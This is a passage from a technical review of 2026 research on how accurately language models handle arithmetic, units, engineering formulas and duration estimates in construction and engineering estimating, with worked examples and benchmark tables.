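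Some of this shortfall is due to the task. Brelih and colleagues note that engineers can produce different valid quotations for similar enquiries, depending on their interpretation and experience, so a model that proposed a reasonable three boreholes would still be marked wrong if the engineer had quoted four. An email about a residential development may contain nothing that determines the number. TakeoffBench models had a drawing to measure, but here the model had to make a professional judgement, and it listed its answer alongside items it had read directly from the email. Brelih and colleagues recommend that the model propose services and draft the text, and that fixed rules and an engineer settle the quantities. They did not test the prices, which the firm already had on its own list.

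## Arithmetic done by the model itself

A language model without a code tool usually multiplies an estimate's quantities by its unit rates and adds up the amounts correctly when the numbers are short. With longer numbers, it makes a few recurring kinds of errors, which several studies from 2026 explain.

### How a model adds two numbers

Software splits text into tokens, the pieces a model processes, and it splits numbers differently for different models. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) explains that GPT-5's software groups digits in threes from the left, so 4826157 becomes 482, 615 and 7. Gemini 2.5 appears to receive one token per digit. The model writes its answer from left to right, one token at a time. At each step, a mechanism called attention sets how much weight each earlier token gets. To add correctly, the model has to put nearly all of the weight on the matching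 digits of the two numbers and on whatever determines the carry.

The difficulty is that carries travel from right to left. Here are two subtotals, $4,826,157 and $1,973,846, added by hand.

| | Millions | Hundred thousands | Ten thousands | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 4 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Second number | 1 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
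| Column sum | 5 | 17 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| Carry coming in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer | 6 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

When a model adds $4,826,157 and $1,973,846, the second digit of the answer is 7 or 8, depending on whether the column to its right carries. That column and the next three each sum to 9, so each carries only if it receives a carry. The model therefore needs the units column, which it writes last, to get the second digit right. The correct answer is $6,800,003. If the model misses the carry into the second digit but writes the other digits correctly, it gets $6,700,003, which is $100,000 too low. If it ignores the carry from the units, it gets $6,799,993, which is only $10 too low. If it reads the second number one column too far to the left, it gets $24,564,617.

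Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied the internals of a small open model, Qwen3-4B, during 10,000 additions of three ten-digit numbers. Their evidence suggests that the model holds the incoming carry as a continuous quantity, which it then rounds down to a whole number. This quantity is the sum of the next column divided by 10, plus the sum of the one after divided by 100, and so on. For the second digit above, it is 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.009 + 0.0009 + 0.00013, or 1.00003. The right carry is 1, but a downward error of more than 0.00003 turns it into 0. Wen and colleagues estimate the model's internal noise at about 0.05, enough to make this carry wrong about half the time. If the quantity were 1.5, the same noise would not change the carry.

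The formula fits the observed error rates fairly well (R² of 0.80), and errors cluster where the carry value is close to a whole number. Combining column sums read from the model's internal state with the true carries gave the right digit 96.0% of the time, while combining the true column sums with the model's own carries gave only 90.5%. The carry is therefore the weaker part, at least in this one small model.

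### Longer and longer numbers

Bie and colleagues tested larger models with the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." For every length from 1 to 100 digits, they drew 100 random pairs of numbers, or 10,000 additions per model. Other prompts did not give significantly better results. Every model that worked without code became much less accurate as the numbers grew longer, and most already got a noticeable share of the sums wrong at 20 digits.

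Most of the failures are of two kinds. In a close carry error, the model carries when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when it adds up to 10, as in the answer of $6,700,003 above. In a misalignment error, the model shifts one number sideways, as in the answer of $24,564,617. Together they account for 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4% by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9% by GPT-5. Claude mostly made close carry errors, while the other two mostly misaligned the numbers.

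Tokenization probably causes some of the misalignment. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, whose tokens hold up to three digits, most often shifted a number by three places, whereas the Gemini models most often shifted it by one. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no short token at the end. Singh and Strouse, whom Bie and colleagues cite, had earlier found that GPT-4 was more accurate when separators grouped the digits from the right. Writing numbers with commas, as in 4,826,157, is therefore an easy precaution.

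Close carry errors looked more like independent events. If the model gets each of a sum's n close carries wrong with probability p, it gets the whole sum right with probability (1 − p)^n. About one column in five is a close carry, so a 20-digit sum has about four, and an error rate of 1% on each would give a 96% chance of a correct answer. This rule matched the small Gemma 3 model closely and the other models less well. Several of the other models did better on the last close carry than the rule predicts.

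Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly perfect at every length when it could run code, because it usually wrote a short Python script to do the sum. It still made a few errors, either by not using the tool or by miscopying the tool's answer.

Totals in an estimate rarely have more than nine digits, so most of these lengths are far beyond professional use. But the test is easier in another respect, because it adds only two numbers at a time and the carry is always 0 or 1. When a model totals a forty-line estimate, the carry can be as high as 39.

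### A formula for the decline

Raju and Netrapalli offer a more general account. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, start from an imaginary model that never makes mistakes and suppose that a real model's attention differs from it slightly. Each irrelevant digit then gets a little weight that it should not have. Because a long sum consists of the same ten digits over and over, these small errors tend to add up instead of cancelling, and the model writes a wrong digit once their total crosses a threshold. With a few further assumptions, this gives the accuracy a for numbers of length c:

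a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here Γ is the gamma function and γ its incomplete version, so the ratio always lies between 0 and 1. The parameter r is a noise rate, and q is roughly the number of ways in which a digit can plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, the formula simplifies to a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). For DeepSeek R1 adding two numbers, the best fit is r = 0.00389 and q = 2.33, which gives these accuracies:

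| Digits in each number | 5 | 7 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from the formula | over 99.9% | 99.7% | 93% | 45% | 12% |

As numbers get longer, accuracy stays near 100% and then falls quickly, so a model that passes a trial on short numbers may still fail on numbers two or three times as long.

Raju and Netrapalli checked the formula on eight tasks, including addition, multiplication and reversing a list, with three models and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted well almost everywhere. A simpler rule that assumes a constant chance of error per digit did not fit, which they attribute to correlated errors within an answer. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition, and they suspect it uses different methods for different lengths. When the prompt specified a step-by-step method, the formula fitted that model too.

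The good fit is only limited evidence for the mechanism. Each combination of model and task gets its own r and q, so the formula cannot predict accuracy on a new task, and a version in which the errors partly cancel fits about equally well. The attention account does have some practical support. Gemini 2.5 Flash multiplied far more accurately when prompted to label every digit with its place value, and it then beat the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro working from an ordinary prompt.

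### Multiplication, typed, pictured and spoken

Long multiplication takes more steps than addition, because the model must multiply every digit of one number by every digit of the other and then add the partial products. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, measure a problem's difficulty by its arithmetic load, which is the total number of digits in the two numbers times the number of nonzero digits. For 47 × 36 the load is 4 × 4 = 16. They gave models the same 10,000 multiplications as text, as images and, where possible, as audio. The table shows the load at which their fitted accuracy curves drop to 50%.

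| Model | Typed digits | Digits in an image | Number words in an image | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 | 53 | 53 | 54 |
| GPT-4o | 53 | 52 | 52 | 53 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74 | 75 | 74 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 69 | 67 | 61 | – |
| Grok 4.20 | 70 | 62 | 51 | – |

An ordinary line in an estimate can come close to these limits. The house in Handoff's example needed 2,235 square feet of metal roofing. At an invented rate of $7.85 per square foot, the two numbers to multiply have seven digits in total, none of them zero, and the load is 49. On the fitted curves, Gemini 2.5 Flash gets such a multiplication right about 64% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 96%.

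The format mattered much less than the load, except for GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 with pictures of number words. In separate checks, the models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time in every format, so most errors came from the calculation. The images were clean renderings, though, and a scanned price list would add reading errors.

Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes up to a load of 100 and began to make them only at about 360, equivalent to two ten-digit numbers. It took over an hour per format, while other models took minutes, and it used at least ten times as many tokens.

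Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested whether Wen and colleagues' account of carries also explains multiplication errors. They gave five small open models 16,991 problems, from one digit by one digit to three digits by four, and let them write only the answer. The best model got 60.8% right and the worst 25.0%. When Bolton and colleagues fitted the carry formula to Qwen3.5-2B's errors on two-digit multiplications, it predicted them worse than a constant would have (R² of −1.74). Problems without carries were easier, so carries did matter. But the quantity carried into a column can reach 17 in a two-digit multiplication, compared with less than 3 when adding three numbers, and errors in the partial products obscure the pattern.

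In multiplication, when Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% expected by chance. Other Qwen models showed a weaker version of this pattern, and the Llama and Gemma models showed none, so it may be specific to the Qwen family. In the highest places of the longest products, most wrong digits were off by one, as in addition.

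### What newer models can do

Newer versions have replaced most of the models in these tests, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) reports results for their successors from the first half of 2026 on 44 kinds of small numerical task, such as adding, comparing and converting numbers.

| Model | Numbers of familiar length | Longer numbers |
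|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 92.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3, extended reasoning | 86.4% | 85.0% |

Extended reasoning greatly improved Gemini 3's arithmetic on longer numbers, where the model can write out the carries, but it used 21 times as many tokens and made results slightly worse on familiar lengths.

The models of autumn 2026 calculate very precisely on engineering problems. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, asked twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, for the load at which a steel beam collapses or the speed at which a spinning disk bursts. No model's median error exceeded 0.014%, which would be less than $3 on the $18,480 floor slab. The models did these calculations without a Python tool,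 which was available only in a separate part of the experiment. Each model did only ten or twenty such calculations, and slightly inexact answers could still count as precise, so the test does not show how these models would do on exact 20-digit sums. Precise arithmetic did not guarantee a sound answer, and three of the models accepted beams loaded 10% to 30% beyond their collapse load in other questions.

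### Why a wrong total often looks right

Most readers check whether a total is about the right size, and models usually get the size right. Bolton and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-2B's wrong products in their test were off by only 1.1% on average. They link this to earlier findings that models represent a number's rough size separately from its exact digits.

If the model writes $17,344.75 for the roofing line instead of the correct $17,544.75, the amount is 1.1% too low and implies a rate of $7.76 per square foot instead of $7.85. The first two digits and the cents are correct, and a missing $200 is easy to miss in a $300,000 estimate. Misaligned digits are easier to catch, as are many power-of-ten errors in unit conversions. Few reviewers would accept $24.6 million as the sum of two subtotals below $5 million. The arithmetic errors that survive a quick read are therefore likely to be wrong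 carries and single wrong digits.

### Five hundred lines

Even a small error rate matters in a long document. If a model gets each line right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets all n lines right with probability p^n. At 99.9% accuracy over 500 lines, that probability is 0.999^500, or about 61%. The table shows the chance that at least one line is wrong.

| Accuracy per line | 10 lines | 50 lines | 100 lines | 500 lines |
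|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | 39% | 63% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 39% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% |

Balter and colleagues' curve puts GPT-5.4's accuracy at about 99.9% for multiplying a two-digit number by a three-digit one. Accuracy is 96% for lines like the roofing example, so even a 50-line estimate made up of such lines would have only a 13% chance of being free of errors.

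Errors are probably not fully independent, since Raju and Netrapalli found them correlated within a single answer. If they cluster, more documents are free of errors than the rule predicts, but a document with one error is likely to contain others. A reviewer who finds one wrong product should therefore recalculate every line, which takes a few seconds in a spreadsheet.

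## Units, powers of ten and the choice of formula

Recalculating a line catches arithmetic errors, but an engineering calculation can be wrong even when its arithmetic is right. A number can have the wrong unit, such as cubic yards instead of cubic metres, or the right digits at the wrong scale, such as 3,630 metres instead of 36.3. The formula can also belong to a different case, as in the first section's example of the formula for a beam with fixed ends. Strong models now rarely get units wrong in short problems that state every unit. They still make unit and scale errors when a calculation mixes systems of units, when a unit appears far from its number, or when the language counts in ten-thousands. Formula errors persist even in short problems and are harder to detect.

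### Which unit slips a reader notices

A floor slab 120 feet long, 80 feet wide and 6 inches (0.5 feet) thick has a volume of 120 × 80 × 0.5 = 4,800 cubic feet. At 27 cubic feet per cubic yard, that is about 178 cubic yards. At 150 pounds per cubic foot, the concrete weighs 720,000 pounds, or 360 short tons of 2,000 pounds each. If the mix needs 30 US gallons of water per cubic yard, the job takes about 5,333 US gallons. The table shows how some common mistakes change these figures.

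| Slip | Result | Correct figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports cubic feet as cubic yards | 4,800 cu yd | 178 cu yd | 27 times too large |
| Leaves the thickness in inches | 2,133 cu yd | 178 cu yd | 12 times too large |
| Divides by 9, as if for square yards | 533 cu yd | 178 cu yd | 3 times too large |
| Writes 6 inches as 0.6 feet | 213 cu yd | 178 cu yd | +20% |
| Reports cubic metres as cubic yards | 136 cu yd | 178 cu yd | −24% |
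| Uses long tons of 2,240 pounds | 321 tons | 360 tons | −11% |
| Uses imperial gallons | 4,441 gallons | 5,333 gallons | −17% |

A mixer truck carries roughly ten cubic yards, so anyone who has ordered concrete will see that 2,133 cubic yards, or 213 truckloads, is absurd for this slab. The last four results look reasonable, and a cost wrong by the same percentages would still fall within the outer limits that AACE gives for a Class 4 estimate, the kind used in feasibility studies. A reviewer who checks only whether a figure is about the right size will therefore miss these errors. The reviewer has to look for "tons" and "gallons" used without a qualifier and ask which kind the author meant.

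Mixing unit systems can also make a price wrong when both inputs are correct. The $250 rate in the first section is per cubic metre. Multiplying it by this slab's 178 cubic yards gives about $44,400. The slab's volume is only 136 cubic metres, so it should cost about $34,000, and the total is 31% too high.

Engineers often check a formula's dimensions, confirming that a length comes out as a length and a force as a force. This catches a missing factor, such as when someone calculates a volume from only two lengths. It doesn't catch metres used in place of centimetres, since both are units of length, or the wrong beam formula.

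### How often models get units wrong

Unit errors were common in early 2025. In *Text2Model*, Rupprecht, Kumar and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to write 26 simulation programs for chemical reactors from descriptions that gave values in varying units. They counted 50 faulty conversions and 63 unit conflicts, such as joules and calories in the same equation, an average of more than four unit errors per program.

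*ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of engineering problems whose latest version covers models from 2026, provides the best evidence of improvement. Experts wrote 150 templates in five branches of engineering, with subjects from reactor design to soil mechanics. Each template is a short program that picks realistic input values, writes the question, and calculates the answer and every intermediate quantity. Gull and colleagues generated 15 versions of each template and gave all 2,250 problems to eleven models, without tools. Their software marks a final answer correct if it is within about 0.2% of the true value, with some allowance for rounding, and recalculates the arithmetic in the model's working. The table shows seven of the models.

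| Model | Final answers correct | Templates solved in all 15 versions | Correct answers with a flagged arithmetic slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.8% | 90% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.7% | 87% | 14.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.0% | 83% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 96.9% | 72% | 7.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 94.2% | 73% | 9.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 51% | 23.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80.8% | 31% | 14.7% |

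GPT-5.4 mini got 96.9% of its answers right but solved all 15 versions of only 72% of the templates. A firm that tests a model on one worked example therefore learns little about how it will do on the same calculation with other inputs. The last column counts correct answers in which software flagged a line of working as not following from its own numbers. An expert read 189 of these flags and confirmed 171 as real errors. The software has more to flag when a model shows more arithmetic, so the column is not a ranking of the models' skill.

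Three experts then read each of 137 wrong answers from four models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemma 4 26B and gpt-oss-20b. Each expert named the most fundamental error in each answer, for a total of 411 readings.

| Main error | Easy problems | Intermediate | Advanced | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 69 | 113 | 79 | 261 |
| Formula or principle | 2 | 33 | 38 | 73 |
| Set-up or assumption | 2 | 26 | 9 | 37 |
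| Sign or direction | 0 | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Invented content | 2 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Unit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No error found | 3 | 12 | 6 | 21 |

Experts named a unit error in only one of 411 readings. They read only answers that the software had marked wrong, and the software accepts answers that differ from the true value by a fixed unit factor, such as the 1,000 between metres and millimetres. This rule allows correct answers in another unit, but it may also accept answers at the wrong scale, so the true number of scale errors could be higher. An answer with both a wrong formula and a wrong unit would be counted as a formula error.

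Even so, the models of autumn 2026 gave precise answers in Yang and Wang's tests, which would be unlikely if they often made unit errors. When a short problem in English gives each quantity with its unit, a reviewer's time is better spent checking the formula and the arithmetic than the units.

### The same quantity in another notation

The wording of a question can bring unit errors back, at least in small models. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) used a program to write 3,600 short problems and restate them with fractions or percentages in place of decimals, words in place of digits, scientific notation, or a smaller unit, for 8,600 questions in all. The five systems tested were Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B at two levels of compression, GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral Small 4. All are open-weight models, which anyone can download, and most are small.

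Atta-Duncan scored every answer in two ways. Strict scoring accepted only number formats that the marking program could read, which excluded numbers such as 1.494 × 10⁴. Models often answered in scientific notation when the question used it, so strict accuracy on those questions was between 0.5% and 34.7%. Audited scoring first converted such answers to a readable format, and accuracy rose to between 88.6% and 99.6%. Most of the apparent failures were therefore marking errors. Automatic checks on a model's figures can also reject correct numbers because of their format.

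Mistral Small 4 solved 98.0% of the original problems but only 69.9% of the same problems restated in a smaller unit, even after the scoring was audited. One question asks for the total length in metres of 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long. The model correctly calculated 3,630 centimetres and then answered 3,630 metres. Of its 301 errors on the restated problems, 265 were wrong by an exact power of ten: 96 by a factor of 10, 70 by 100 and 99 by 1,000.

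These errors were concentrated in two of the four problem types. Mistral was right 44% of the time when it had to multiply a length and 61% when it had to take a fraction of a capacity, compared with 98% when it added volumes and 94% when it subtracted distances. The other four systems got 97% to 99.9% of the converted questions right. Their median answer lengths ranged from 53 to 205 tokens, compared with 11 for Mistral, so Mistral may have left out the conversion step. Short answers to questions that need a conversion are therefore worth checking.

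Fractions caused smaller losses. When a question gave 3/4 of a litre instead of 0.75, Mistral and the three Qwen systems lost 6 to 9 percentage points. American drawings give many dimensions in fractions of an inch, so a firm that uses a small model on them should test it with fractions.

Asking the same question in several notations and comparing the answers was a poor way to detect errors. Across 120 problems, the answers disagreed in 122 of 1,200 comparisons, and only one disagreement revealed a real error. Most of these problems were easy for the models, so there were few errors to find.

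Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, offer a possible explanation for right numbers with wrong units. They asked models to compare quantities such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. The models' answers were more consistent with using the number and the unit as separate cues than with converting both quantities to the same unit. In this example the cues conflict, because 110 is larger than 1.2 but a metre is larger than a centimetre. Accuracy fell when the two quantities were close. A model that handles the number and the unit partly separately could easily get the number right and the unit wrong, although the experiment did not test calculations.

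### A new unit halfway through

Long calculations often change units, for example when one table is in minutes and the next is in hours. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, imitated this with school word problems. They gave 13 models the first steps of a correct solution to finish, then restated one intermediate result in another unit, so that 240 minutes of jogging became 14,400 seconds. The restated value was correct, so the models only had to keep track of the unit. In a separate test, the researchers put a wrong sum into the first steps. Each test used 100 problems, and the table shows the share that models solved before and after the change.

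| Model | Unit restated: before | After | Wrong sum inserted: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 83% | 50% | 80% | 22% |
| GPT-4o mini | 97% | 77% | 98% | 73% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 85% | 74% | 95% | 39% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 91% | 99% | 92% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100% | 93% | 99% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Mistral Large | 97% | 96% | 97% | 89% |

When the unit was changed, GPT-4o mini tended to keep using the new one. In one problem that required minutes, it gave 9,600 seconds as its final answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given 10,800 seconds in a similar problem, noticed the mismatch and converted the figure back to 180 minutes. Aravindan and Kejriwal observed that models often checked the earlier steps after a wrong sum but tended not to comment on a change of unit.

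These drops overstate the problem. Many of the questions were worded only as "how long", and the scoring accepted only one number, so a correct answer in seconds counted as wrong. Among the unit results, only the drops for Ministral 3B and GPT-4o mini were statistically significant. The larger models could mostly follow a stated change of unit. The test did not cover the harder case where a number moves between sheets without a unit.

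### Number words and distant headings

Chinese and Japanese group digits in fours where English groups them in threes. The Chinese *wan* is 10,000 and *yi* is 100 million. South Asian English has the *lakh*, 100,000, and the *crore*, 10 million. Converting these units to millions or billions means moving the decimal point as well as changing the word, so a misplaced decimal point changes the value by a power of ten.

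Older models often mistranslated large number units. *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on business sentences. From Chinese to English, the models translated these units correctly 78% of the time on average, the lowest rate among ten kinds of number. Llama 3.1 8B turned yearly revenue of $100 billion into $10 billion. Converting the numbers with ordinary software worked better than explaining the conversion rules in the prompt.

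Models were still making errors of scale in 2026. According to *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a test of how models answer from supplied documents, models often answered Japanese business questions with 760 million yen when the correct figure was 7.6 billion. In Japanese, that figure is 76 *oku* (an *oku* is 100 million), so the models were off by one decimal place. *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (2026) describes a similar failure in models with about 35 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Asked for an amount in units of 10,000 yuan, one model found the right inputs but answered −1,936.82 instead of −19,368.16.

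The strongest models seem to have learned number words. In *LastWords* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 made almost no errors in forming number names, and its few misses pointed to a fault in the test, but the test didn't involve converting amounts of money inside a longer task. Speech recognition adds another risk. *SpeakPay* (2026) adapted a small speech recogniser to Nepali payment requests, and it got one number wrong in 25 of 60 test recordings. Most often it added or dropped a zero, for example by writing 65,000 for 650,000 (6.5 lakh). A site manager who dictates quantities should compare the transcript with the drawing before a model uses it.

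In long documents, the unit may be far from the number. A financial table may say "in thousands" once, at the top of a page, and an engineering table usually puts its units in the column headings. Software that converts pages to text can then attach a number to the wrong heading, which changes its value even though every digit is correct. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of 4,317 pages, treats such mistakes as critical because one of them can mislead a reader even if the rest of the page is perfect. Common measures of text similarity barely change when a single digit is wrong. An early version of the benchmark's own measure penalised an inserted decimal point, such as 3.5 for 35, too lightly in 44% of the tables tried. The best specialised reading software scored 90.1 out of 100 on the benchmark, and the best general vision model scored 85.7.

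Errors can also arise after the software has read a table correctly. In *TrustDABench*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models code tools and questions about spreadsheets. They then altered the files in ways that left the right answer unchanged, such as converting a column and its label to another unit. Claude Sonnet 5, the model least affected by the changes, got 9.1% of the altered versions of questions it had first answered correctly wrong. That figure is an average over twelve kinds of change, including rescaling.

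Shi and colleagues also removed information that a question depended on, or made it contradictory, to see whether models would decline to answer or ask for clarification. The best model, GPT-5.5, earned 24% of the available marks. If a table is missing its "in thousands" label, a model is therefore more likely to guess the scale than to ask about it. Software that stores each number with its unit can catch some of these errors, but someone has to enter the right unit first.

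### Formulas that do not fit the case

In Gull and colleagues' expert readings, errors in the formula or set-up made up 5% of all errors on easy problems and 34% on advanced ones. Such errors matter even more in *TPS-CalcBench* (Zheng, Qiao and Huang, 2026), a benchmark on the heat shields of vehicles that fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Its 420 problems come from one graduate textbook. An engineer can solve them with pen and paper, but has to know which formula holds at the given speed, altitude and surface conditions.

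Zheng and colleagues scored the final number separately from the reasoning. The table shows how close the numbers were and how often the answers had the right unit for five of the models, all from late 2025 or early 2026.

| Model | Within 1% | Wrong by 50% or more, or missing | Correct unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 51.9% | 9.3% | 87.6% |
| GLM-5 | 47.1% | 9.8% | 86.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.9% | 19.3% | 85.0% |
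| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.6% | 23.3% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 52.1% | 52.6% |

The last column looks much worse than Gull and colleagues' single unit error. GPT-5.2 gave no usable answer to 5% of the problems, and in about another 7% it answered but the unit didn't match. The check compares unit labels, so it can reject an equivalent unit that the software doesn't recognise, and it treats a missing label the same as a wrong conversion. But these problems are also harder and involve less familiar quantities, and weaker models clearly did worse on units.

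Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, graded the reasoning in each solution on eight aspects, including the formula, the units, the arithmetic and the stated assumptions. Wrong formulas were the most frequent type of error it identified, at about 18% of the total, and invented formulas or constants made up another 14%. These shares are rough because many of the grader's replies were cut off before they listed any errors.

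Zheng and colleagues repeated the test with two kinds of help to separate calculation errors from errors in choosing a formula. In one run, a Python interpreter did each arithmetic step that the model wrote down. In the other, the model received a one-page list of the 20 formulas the benchmark uses most. The overall score combines the eight graded aspects on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Help | Change in overall score | Answers within 1% |
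|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | – | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | Calculator | +2.1 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | Formula sheet | +2.3 | 54.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | – | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Calculator | +2.7 | 38.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Formula sheet | +5.0 | 40.5% |

Using a calculator did not change the grades for formula choice, and GPT-5.2 still missed the 1% band on 43% of the problems. Arithmetic errors therefore explain only a small part of the shortfall. The formula sheet helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 more than the calculator did, which suggests that this model lacked some of the formulas. The sheet and the calculator helped GPT-5.2 about equally.

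The gains are weak evidence. Zheng and colleagues estimate an uncertainty of 3 to 5 points in their overall scores, although they expect comparisons between runs to be more reliable. All six percentages in the last column are exact multiples of 1/42, so the runs probably used 42 problems rather than all 420. If so, each model answered two more problems correctly with the calculator.

Gull and colleagues ran similar experiments on newer models. Supplying the governing equations raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 81.0% to 87.8% but made no clear difference to GPT-5.4 mini or Claude Sonnet 5. Offering those two a Python interpreter made no clear difference either. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before answering raised its accuracy on the full set from 85.2% to 96.9%. Most of its wrong answers had been calculation slips, which the extra reasoning seems to have fixed. No comparable result exists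 yet for the specialist problems, where the choice of formula matters most.

A wrong formula can produce a right answer. In one of Zheng and colleagues' problems, models had to prove that, at very high speeds, the pressure on a body stops depending on its Mach number. GPT-5.2 reached the right conclusion with a theory for moderate supersonic speeds, which fails at very high ones. It scored 20 out of 100 and GLM-5, which used the right theory, scored 100, although both would have passed a check of the final answer.

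The risk of error is greatest in specialised subjects. GPT-5.2 averaged 93 on Newtonian theory, a standard method that many textbooks explain, and 12 on viscous interaction, which few sources cover outside specialist books. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to how often each subject appears in training text. *Using large language models for solving thermodynamic problems* (Loubet, Zittlau and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from 2022 to 2024 on 22 problems and found that wrong assumptions were already among the main faults.

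Other models are poor at spotting formula errors. Gull and colleagues planted 60 misstated formulas in solutions whose final answers were correct, and their software for checking numbers caught none of them. Four models that judged the solutions step by step caught between 13% and 37% of the misstated formulas, but at least 43 of 60 (about 72%) planted arithmetic errors.

A stated assumption makes a wrong formula easy to find, as with the beam in the first section. In Zheng and colleagues' grades, however, stating and justifying assumptions was the weakest of the eight aspects for every model with detailed scores. Anyone who asks a model for a calculation should therefore ask it to write, next to each formula, the conditions under which it holds, so that an engineer can compare them with the actual case.

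## Durations, effort and schedules

A takeoff error can lengthen a schedule as well as raise a cost. If the estimator misreads the thickness of the first section's floor slab, a crew that fixes 1.2 tonnes of steel a day needs most of an extra day to fix the additional reinforcement.

A planner has to estimate how long each activity takes and arrange the activities into a schedule that breaks no rules. Software can check a schedule against every stated rule, but only records of past work can show whether a duration is realistic. Language models working alone often fail at both tasks. Letting a solver calculate the dates is a ready remedy for the scheduling errors, but the duration estimates have no such remedy.

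### How long a person would take

In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 how many minutes an expert would need for tasks from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 requests to fix or extend real software, which annotators sorted into four time bands, from under 15 minutes to over four hours. Cybench contains hacking-competition challenges with recorded solving times. The prompts included the task description and examples of easy and hard tasks.

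On the software tasks, both models' estimates bunched together, so they distinguished poorly between the longer tasks. On Cybench, the models ranked the tasks roughly correctly but consistently overestimated the times. This may be partly because Cybench records how long the first successful team took, and a typical expert would be slower. Bunched estimates are a particular problem in a schedule because they tend to understate the length of long activities, which often set the critical path.

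Liu and colleagues' own method does not ask a model for a time at all. It works out a task's difficulty from which models solve it and converts the difficulty into minutes. If θ is a model's ability, b the task's difficulty and a how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones, the chance of success is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Across 170 tasks with known human times, each extra unit of difficulty multiplied the time by about 2.26. A task two units harder than a 30-minute one should take 30 × 2.26², or about 153 minutes. On Cybench, 92.3% of predictions made this way fell between half and twice the recorded time. A simpler baseline, which used only the share of models that solved each task, greatly underestimated the times.

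This method cannot help a planner much because it needs many models to attempt the task itself, with a clear pass or fail, and no one can arrange that for an excavation. Liu and colleagues also left out Cybench tasks that no model solved. The models' poor direct estimates are more relevant to a construction or engineering schedule.

### Story points

Software teams often estimate effort in story points, which are relative scores. An item worth five points should need more work than one worth three, but a point doesn't represent a fixed amount of time, and each team has its own scale.

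In *Agile Story Point Estimation with Large Language Models*, Shetty, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) gave four models the titles and descriptions of work items from 16 projects. The table shows the average correlation between the models' scores and the developers' scores, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. The examples given to the models were five scored items from the same project, chosen to cover the project's whole scoring scale.

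| Estimator | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Regression trained on 80% of the project's items | 0.32 | – |

Two of the models beat the trained regression without seeing any scored items, but a correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about 20% of the variation in scores. Correlation is also unaffected by scale, so a model whose estimates were all ten times too high could still have a correlation of 1. The paper reports no average error and no comparison with always guessing the project's typical score. Gemini's rank correlations with examples are identical, project by project, to one of DeepSeek's columns, which looks like a copying error.

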